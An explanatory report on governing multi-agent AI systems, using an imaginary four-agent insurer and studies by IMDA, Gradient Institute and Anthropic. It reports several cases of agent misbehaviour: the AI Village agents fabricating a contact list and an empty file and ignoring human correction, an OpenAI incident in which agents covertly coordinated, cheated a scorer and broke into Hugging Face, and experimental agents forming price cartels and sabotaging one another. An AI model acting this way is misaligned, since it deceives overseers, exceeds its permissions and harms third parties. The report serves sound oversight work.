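# Governing agentic AI in an organisation: objectives, bias, human oversight and security when several agents work together

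## What agentic systems are and what governing them involves

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and work through documents, often without a person approving each step. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge, for example by passing work to one another or working from the same files.

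The deploying organisation is responsible for governing such a system, whether it built the agents or bought them. It has to decide what the agents may do, keep them within those limits, and notice and correct any deviation, meaning behaviour that departs from what the organisation intended and authorised, whether because of error, gradual drift, bias or an attack.

### The loop and the parts of an agent

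Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on the definition of "agent". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from other systems by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and plans again based on that result. Under their definition, a system without this loop is not an agent, however capable its model is.

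Suppose an agent has to check an insurance claim for a burst pipe. It plans to find out whether the customer was covered on the day, so it queries the policy database, which returns two policies under the same name. Nobody wrote a rule for duplicate names, but the agent decides to compare addresses and runs a second query. A chatbot would have stopped earlier. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, a chatbot answers and waits, whereas an agent checks the results of its actions and changes course.

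A fixed workflow can also call a language model, but a programmer has set the order of the steps, and the model only fills in its part. The insurer Allianz describes what looks like one in *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Text recognition extracts the details from an invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and the policy number against the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz's German pet insurance processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. So a company can automate a great deal without an agent. An agent's loop lets it handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody can review the steps in advance because the agent chooses them as it goes.

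Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back as input. It is also a natural place for an approval point, where the system must wait for a human decision. The scaffold is software that connects the model to particular tools and services, and often to a memory that outlasts a single exchange. For governance, the surrounding software matters at least as much as the model, because an organisation that rents its model from a developer can still change everything around it. For example, an agent that has no payment tool and cannot send requests to other agents cannot make a payment, whatever text its model produces.

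Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "decide" to describe patterns of behaviour, without making any claim about understanding or intent. An agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

They also warn that agents do best where a program can check the output, as with code, and struggle where checking requires a qualified person, as in law. Insurance claims look closer to law, because whether a policy covers a slow leak behind a wall is a matter of judgement that no program can check.

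### When agents affect one another

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. The most obvious kind is a handoff, in which one agent passes a task or a result to another. A structured handoff must follow a fixed set of fields, while an unstructured one has no required format. In delegation, the first agent hands over some authority along with the task. An organisation can run many copies of one agent design, and each running copy is a separate agent with its own working context.

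Shared files are the link between agents that an organisation is most likely to overlook. Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name described an export of 93 contacts, rather than reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, each running for more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist.

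This began with a message, o3's request. After that, the agents could pick up the error from the file, which all of them could find, without any further messages. A log of only the messages between agents would have missed the most important event, the creation of the file.

Such links can arise without anyone designing them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), its summary of the study by Reid and colleagues, that agents interact either because someone instructs them to or incidentally, when they have independent tasks in the same operating environment.

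### An insurer with four agents

Consider an imaginary insurer that handles 1,000 home-insurance claims a day with four agents. They work in sequence, the simplest of the arrangements that IMDA describes. (In the others a supervising agent calls on specialists, or several agents work at once and hand over when they need to.)

| Agent | What it reads | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
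| Intake | The claimant's form, emails, photographs and invoices | Whether the claim is complete, and what to ask for if it is not | A claim record: claim number, policy number, date of incident, amount claimed, supporting documents |
| Assessment | The claim record, the documents and the policy wording | Whether the policy covers the loss, and for how much | A proposed decision, an amount and the reasons |
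| Fraud check | The claim record, the proposed decision and the customer's earlier claims | Whether anything looks suspicious | A clearance, or a referral to a human investigator |
| Payment | The clearance, the amount and the customer's bank details | Whether the details match and the money can go out | A payment order to the bank and a letter to the claimant |

The fields in the claim record follow Reid and colleagues' example for claims work. All four agents can also read and add to a shared file on each claim, so the payment agent can read a note from the intake agent without the two agents in between passing it on.

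If nearly every claim passes through all four agents, 1,000 claims a day produce about 3,000 handoffs, or one every ten seconds over eight hours. No single employee could follow them all. The insurer is the principal of all four agents, meaning they act on its authority. The claimant is not a principal, even though the intake agent mostly reads what claimants have written. The insurer still has to decide where in this chain a person must give approval.

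Allianz already runs a similar system. In July 2025 it launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz describes the system's seven agents in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. A planner starts the work and a second agent monitors data security. Four others check the cover, verify whether there was a storm, screen for fraud and calculate the amount. An audit agent then summarises the process for a human, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says it takes under five minutes to get from filing to that final review, and claims an 80% cut in processing and settlement time.

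Both accounts are Allianz's statements about its own product, and neither includes an error rate. They also differ slightly on the role of people. In the earlier account, a claims professional makes every payment decision. In the later one, Allianz mentions human handlers only for possible rejections, so it is unclear whether a person still approves each payment, which matters greatly to anyone governing such a system.

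### Four kinds of control

Reid and colleagues sort controls by where they act in the course of a failure, from the deployment conditions that make it more likely to its consequences. Prevention controls act before the failure, while recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage. Assurance means checking that these controls work. Foundational controls supply the identities and records that everything else depends on.

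One mistake can illustrate all four. A claimant sends in a plumber's invoice for $1,250, and the intake agent records it as $12,500.

- Prevention: a simple rule compares the amount in the claim record with the total on the invoice, and the claim cannot move on until they agree.
- Recovery: payments wait in a queue until the evening, and a clerk who sees an odd amount can cancel the order before the money leaves.
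- Assurance: each month staff feed in test claims with altered amounts and count how many the rule stops and how many the clerk catches.
- Foundational: every agent has its own identity, and a log records under that identity what the agent read, wrote and passed on, so that the insurer can trace the wrong figure to intake and not to assessment.

Assurance is probably the easiest to skip, because the insurer can run for months without it and notice nothing wrong. For example, if the clerk has stopped reading the queue, the written procedure still includes the cancellation step even though no one is doing it.

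Reid and colleagues do not prescribe a set of controls, since the choice depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be and what the control costs. A company may therefore accept a fairly high failure rate where the harm is minor. The insurer could reasonably accept some chance of a badly worded acknowledgement but not the same chance of an incorrect payment.

Much of this resembles how companies already manage employees. They limit what each person can access, keep audit trails, and make sure that nobody can both start and approve a large payment. Reid and colleagues think that these practices carry over to agents, and the insurer's separate fraud check is an example. They also list ways in which agents differ from employees. Agents can spread a mistake faster than a person can step in. Copies of one agent share the same flaw, whereas human assessors each have their own. The threat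 of dismissal does not deter an agent, so each agent needs an identifiable person who is answerable for it.

### The guidance that exists, and its force

Two governments have produced the documents most directly useful to organisations deploying agents. The first was Singapore, whose digital ministry (MDDI) announced the launch of IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had sent comments. The new version has a section on the risks of several agents working together and many more case studies from companies.

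IMDA arranges its advice along four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment. For the insurer, this means deciding whether an agent should pay claims at all and, if so, up to what amount. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable, with a clear division of responsibilities and human approval for steps that are costly or hard to undo. The third is technical controls and processes, such as access limits, testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means that people who work with the agents need to know what the agents can do and maintain their own job skills.

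Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes compliance with the framework as voluntary, but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An insurer that follows every recommendation is therefore still accountable for an agent's wrongful refusal.

The Australian document is the study by Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it and released it on 10 August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. It has less official weight than this suggests, because the government does not guarantee its accuracy or commit to any course of action, and Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They sort deployments into three tiers by how much the agents fall under common governance. The imaginary insurer controls all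 four of its agents, so it belongs in the simplest tier.

Cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries have also issued joint guidance on adopting agents, and NIST, the American standards institute, has its own work on the subject. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists the French, British and Spanish data-protection regulators among those that have commented. Almost all of this is advice, and the binding rules are those that applied to the organisation before it had any agents, such as data-protection law or the rules for financial services.

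### How widely organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were reporting on their own employers, and "scaling" can mean many things. The survey's definition of an agent also covers agents that work alone, so the figures do not show how many of these organisations have agents that work together.

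Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. Their evidence comes from conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, not a survey. IMDA, however, says it is common for several agents to work together in an agentic system. Its case studies include a PwC application in Singapore with three agents that draft reports, and Stability Solutions, a company with 26 agents across almost all its functions. Companies that offer themselves as case studies are likely to be ahead of other companies, so Reid and colleagues' Australian finding is probably closer to the ordinary case.

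The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues found systems in which one agent directs a query to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time and the original material passed on in full. The imaginary insurer and Project Nemo are closer to these systems than to a group of agents in open discussion. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation that intentionally connects different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

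They make an exception for unplanned encounters. Productivity agents acting for different employees can end up working in the same documents, calendars and code, so a company may already have a multi-agent system without having set out to build one.

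## Why interaction between agents makes deviation more likely

A system of agents can be unreliable even when the organisation has tested each agent and found it reliable. This is partly because small error rates add up across agents, and partly because language models respond to other agents' messages in ways that are hard to predict from testing each agent alone. Ordinary mistakes are enough to cause problems, but the links between agents can also amplify bias and spread an attacker's instructions.

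### Errors add up along a chain

Suppose each of the insurer's four agents handles 98% of claims correctly. A claim comes out right only if all four handle it correctly, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92%. So about 78 of the day's 1,000 claims go wrong, although each agent mishandles only about 20.

This assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that any one error spoils the claim, and that no agent repairs another's mistake. Independence is close to the worst case, in which the four agents never err on the same claim and spoil 80 claims. If they always erred on the same claims, they would spoil only 20. Repair would also reduce the total, but if the later agents caught half of the errors made before them, about 49 claims would still go wrong.

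Barrak studied a chain of three agents, in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. Reid and colleagues report that in this study a flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. For that chain at least, the assumption that later agents repair nothing was nearly correct. The insurer's nearest equivalent to the plan is the claim record, because every later agent reads it. If claims work behaves like Barrak's chain, spending money on the intake agent's accuracy will do more good than spending the same amount on the payment agent.

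*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case that helps explain why errors survive. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the system produced a confident figure even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Similarly, if the insurer's payment agent compared the amount in the payment order with the amount in the clearance, the two would match even if both came from the same misread invoice. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking the final result against the original task, in addition to having each agent check its own piece.

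### Meaning gets lost at handoffs

A task can also go wrong when no agent has made an obvious mistake. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot accurately passes the request to a booking agent in one sentence, which does not include a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone asked the contractor for the missing details.

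The same problem could be harder to spot at the insurer. A claimant writes that a pipe burst on Sunday and mentions that the wall had felt damp since spring. The intake agent records a burst pipe on Sunday. The record is accurate but omits the damp, which may determine whether the policy covers the loss. The assessment agent will see that detail only if it reads the claimant's original message. A structured handoff would help only if someone had thought to include a field for earlier signs of damage.

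In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues tried to find out how common such failures are. They collected traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. They drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 of these traces with the help of expert annotators, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are toolkits for building multi-agent systems. A language model labelled it, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, so the totals are less certain than the experts' agreement might suggest.

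The 14 kinds fall into three categories. The examples from the insurer are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its task or role, or repeats steps needlessly | The intake agent starts to judge whether the policy covers the loss |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores what another has told it, fails to ask when something is unclear, or acts against its own stated reasoning | The fraud check finds two earlier claims and leaves them out of its clearance |
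| Task verification | Nobody checks the output properly | The letter to the claimant gives a different amount from the payment order |

According to Reid and colleagues, about one failure in three occurred between agents. This is a share of failures, so it does not show how often multi-agent systems fail. It also comes from general-purpose toolkits, so a company whose agents work in a fixed order and pass on a fixed set of fields might well see fewer failures of this kind and more of the others.

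*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better base models will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. In an earlier version of their study, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, the team also tried refining the agents' roles and the way the system directed them, but found these measures insufficient on their own.

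Newer evidence is more favourable to the models and suggests that better ones coordinate better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a computer game together. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes, then abandoned many of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only those running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their work accepted. All the games were still bad. Prompts that prescribed roles or put one agent in charge made little difference, much as in the earlier study.

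### Several checkers can share one mistake

One way to reduce errors is to have several agents judge the same case and take the majority answer. Suppose three checkers decide whether a policy covers a loss, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single checker.

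If the three always err on the same claims, however, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add cost without reducing errors. Most real cases will fall in between. If the checkers' errors always coincide on half of the claims and are independent on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models to see how often they make the same errors. On one public leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

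Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An insurer that buys the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get models that tend to fail together. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

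The calculation about the three checkers depends on how often the models err on the same claims. The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It cannot be used directly in that calculation, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests voting more directly. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the right answer. Models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models may explain some of the shortfall, since the comparison is between a mixed group and its best member. Even so, a company that knew which model was best would have got more right answers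 by using that model alone.

Shared errors also make an agent less reliable at checking another agent's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. An insurer that uses a language model to estimate its assessment agent's error rate should therefore have people check a sample of the same claims.

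Copies of the same model can make the same choices as well as the same errors. In an early run of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, and all of them decided to send requests at a very high rate. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but many doing it at once made the system almost useless. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models.

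### Agents give way to the majority

Agents that discuss a case can also persuade one another to accept a mistake. Developers train language models to be agreeable to their users, and Reid and colleagues think this agreeableness turns into deference when the other party is an agent. Each agent that defers makes the majority look stronger to the next. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity across a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues, who found that an agent's confidence in its first answer is strongly related to whether it later conforms. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which agents criticised one another's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared.

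Anthropic measured the effect with a task called a hidden profile. Four agents have to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, and the facts that would settle the choice in favour of the right one are each known to only one agent. The agents talk and then vote. Over 400 rounds per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence but failed at passing it to one another and having it believed.

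The insurer's fraud check is in much the same position, because it is the only agent that has to check the customer's earlier claims. If it finds a third burst pipe in two years, it should give very little weight to two other agents having found no problem.

Reid and colleagues list several remedies for conformity:

- The agents give their first answers blind, before they see anyone else's, and speak in a different order each time.
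- One agent has the job of disagreeing.
- The software shortens the record of the discussion, so that the agents do not read the majority answer over and over.
- A prompt asks each agent to reconsider its position before it answers again.
- The agents run on different models and with different prompts.

Blind answers keep agents from influencing each other's initial judgements, but they would not have been enough to solve the hidden-profile task. Each agent also had to share the information that only it had, and the others had to give that information due weight.

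Making the agents more trusting would not be enough either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could spot the liar by comparing them, but it was not warned that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. More suspicion would have helped the Sonnet models, but a more suspicious agent will also be quicker to dismiss the one agent that holds the decisive fact. Anthropic therefore argues that no single setting for trust can fix both problems.

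### A false belief can outlive its source

A group can come to share a false belief without any vote or discussion, as the AI Village agents did with their 93-person contact list. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' account, the agents wanted to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. Before inventing the list, o3 had invented a budget for the event. During the four-day search that followed Sonnet's empty file, Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the help desk. AI Digest's timeline adds that o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist.

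People failed for days to correct the agents, and the agents' memories are a likely reason. According to AI Digest, the other agents tended to take claims at face value and record them in their memories as facts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action log. But its memory consists of summaries, and after enough rounds of summarising only the conclusion is left. A person who told one of the agents that the list had never existed was contradicting the agent's memory, which had no record of where the claim about the list had come from.

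True information did not spread in the same way. Gemini, the agent running Google's model, emailed all the others a picture it had made for the event, and they ignored it. AI Digest is still exploring why some things enter the agents' collective memory and others do not.

The meaning of words can drift in the same way. Suppose the insurer's agents can look up earlier claims as examples. The intake agent once writes "documents complete" when a claimant has only promised to send the invoice, and the assessment agent approves the claim. Both agents later find this claim in the files and treat it as normal. After a few weeks, the phrase no longer means what the insurer intended, and nobody can say when the rule changed.

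Reid and colleagues suggest regularly checking facts and terms against an outside source, and labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. Such a label would have shown that Sonnet had made the contact file itself and had found nothing to put in it.

This was one incident in mid-2025, and o3 made things up much more often than the other agents, so it can't be used to estimate how common such episodes are. Still, it required only a shared folder, a memory and a request from a colleague, and many offices will give their agents all three.

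### Coordination that nobody authorised

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, agents it had meant to keep apart found one another and began to work together. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

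METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The cheating began with tasks the agents could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, then worked together to fool the program they thought would score them. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they had read about a further check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

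The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time of the attack quickly joined in.

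Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to touch a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed as if someone with authority had approved. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in this way under certain conditions, but not how likely this is elsewhere. The insurer has little reason to expect a break-in from its four agents, because the setting was unusual. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, it ran with reduced safeguards, and its task was to break into software. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the instructions and software surrounding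 the public ChatGPT can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. That figure is OpenAI's own and comes from the same kind of hacking exercise. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training, and it relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material, though it describes them as often unreliable.

The conditions that led to it are more ordinary. The agents had tasks they could not finish and rarely gave up on, a shared place to write, and a readiness to accept approval from one another. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate, and that they often began with an agent leaving itself a note. An intake agent that has to get an invoice from a plumber who has gone out of business also has a task it cannot finish, so it needs a way to hand the claim back to a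 person.

Anthropic saw unauthorised behaviour in settings closer to business. It had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, without telling them to form a cartel. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

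In another experiment, three agents each had to port the same program to a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. With all the models, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after a lockout. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use. A similar conflict could arise if two managers unknowingly gave their agents contradictory orders.

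### When agents correct one another

Interaction can also improve results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within those parts, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

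Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found things that the separate agents had missed. Anthropic did not run the group without mutual review, so it is unclear how much the review contributed. The task also suited cooperation, because an agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. When an intake agent misreads an invoice, however, it spoils the work of everyone after it.

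A checking agent is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Using a different model helps, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the gain shrinks as models get better. It also helps if the checker gives its own answer before it sees the proposed decision.

Access to outside facts probably matters more than using checkers from different companies or preventing them from seeing each other's answers. If the intake agent has recorded a $1,250 invoice as $12,500, three checkers with both safeguards may still pass the claim if they see only the claim record. One checker that opens the invoice could notice the error.

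The AI Village shows the limits of these safeguards. Its four agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet all four joined the search for the list, even though people kept telling them it did not exist. A checker that finds the truth may still fail to act on it, so wherever the insurer can state a check as a fixed rule, such as stopping any claim whose amount differs from the invoice, it should apply that rule rather than rely on the agents' agreement.

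## Deciding what to deploy, with how much autonomy, and who answers for it

Before choosing specific safeguards, an organisation has to know which agents it already has, whether a task needs one agent or several, who governs each agent, how freely each may act, and who is accountable. It makes sense to answer these questions in that order. For example, an organisation cannot set limits for an agent it does not know it has.

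### Listing the agents already in use

A company may have more agents than it approved. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers of office software are building agents into everyday tools, so non-technical staff get them by default. Employees can also install open-source agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant used through chat apps. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on work devices that hold sensitive data.

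IMDA calls uncontrolled growth in the number of agents "agent sprawl". It proposes a central system that issues every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. This system covers only the agents that went through it, so the insurer must also search for others in purchase records, the release notes of software it already owns, and the access logs of its claims database. The list should give each agent's supplier and owner, what it can read and change, and which other agents it can reach through messages or shared files.

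Suppose the search finds an assistant that an update added to the insurer's email software. It drafts replies to claimants and saves attachments to the shared claim file. Because the payment agent reads that file, the assistant has been a fifth agent in the claims system, and the insurer had assessed only the other four. Switching off the assistant's access to the file leaves only those four in the system.

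The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default allows an agent that comes with purchased software to act only within the vendor's own product, according to IMDA's case study. The vendor has presumably tested its agent there, but may not have tested it on actions that involve other companies' systems.

### Whether the task needs an agent, or several

IMDA recommends asking first whether a fixed workflow would be enough, as do Reid and colleagues. Much of the insurer's payment step could be a fixed workflow. An ordinary program can compare the amount in the payment order with the amount in the clearance, and will do it the same way every time. The agent is useful for the rest, such as working out why a bank account is in a different name from the policy.

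If the task does need an agent, the next choice is between one and several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of 260 combinations of model, design and test. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same for every design. One design used a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers, worked under an orchestrator (an agent that assigns and checks the work), debated as equals, or worked under an orchestrator with some direct discussion among themselves.

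The table gives the relative change in average success compared with the single agent on five of the six tests.

| Task | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth test, command-line work, separate agents did 2% better than a single agent and orchestrated agents 19% worse.

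The structure of the task explains much of the spread. In financial analysis, a single agent went through its sources one at a time and searched too narrowly, while several agents could search in parallel. Success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps. Under an orchestrator, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, and a third made the wall, though only the third was needed. Their messages used up budget that could have gone into reasoning.

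Handling a claim is closer to the Minecraft task in that each step depends on the one before. Parts of a large claim may still suit parallel work, with one agent checking weather records while another prices the repairs. None of the multi-agent designs in the study was a fixed sequence like the insurer's, so the results apply only indirectly to the insurer's design.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. An insurer is unlikely to deploy an agent that gets fewer than half its claims right, so under this rule it should expect no gain in accuracy from adding more agents. The rule is rough because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design for 87% of the held-out test configurations.

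The study's factors for error growth, 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 under an orchestrator, estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service, which is closer to the insurer's work. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations about airline bookings, retail orders and telecom faults, and compared a single agent with a team of three agents running on the same model. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as much text as a single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

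The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Across the main comparisons, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In two comparisons the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so under the rule the team should have won, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit in some comparisons, the team at best tied, while writing 5.5 times as much text. The main reason for having a policy adviser was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably reduce them.

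Part of the loss comes from a flaw in this team. The agent giving orders could not see how the database tools worked, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix that raised this share to 72% in a small trial, but did not repeat the main experiment with it. They also used small and mid-sized models. Anthropic's game experiment suggests that newer models coordinate better, so the loss could be smaller today.

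The evidence still supports starting with one agent. An insurer that thinks it needs four agents should test one agent and the group of four on the same few hundred past claims, with the same total budget, and compare the results.

Splitting the work also has a benefit that neither study measured. IMDA notes that separate agents can have separate tools and permissions. The intake agent reads text from strangers, so it would be unwise to let it make payments too. The insurer may reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for this separation, but it should know how much it is giving up.

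### Who governs every agent involved

Reid and colleagues' three tiers depend on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- One organisation governs every agent, and can inspect, change or stop any of them.
- Several organisations govern their own agents and share a set of rules, which they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform.
- Nobody governs the whole. Agents meet unknown agents on public infrastructure, and each organisation has to treat the others as untrusted until it has verified them.

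Buying an agent does not by itself move a company out of the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But two departments of the same company can belong in the second tier if each runs its own agents under its own authority.

Placing the insurer's four agents in the first tier assumed that the claimant was a person. Suppose a claimant instead asks the AI agent in her browser to file the claim. The system now has a fifth agent, which the insurer cannot inspect or stop. When the insurer's intake agent asks when the leak began, the browser agent does not have this information and supplies a plausible date. No internal review would have detected this, because nothing changed on the insurer's side.

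Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly put such systems in the first tier. They place a claims system like Allianz's Project Nemo in the second tier, along with other services whose trusted customers have accepted terms of use. A system belongs in the third tier if its customers are anonymous or the company cannot rely on them to keep to the terms. Consumers' agents are already starting to use customer-facing services.

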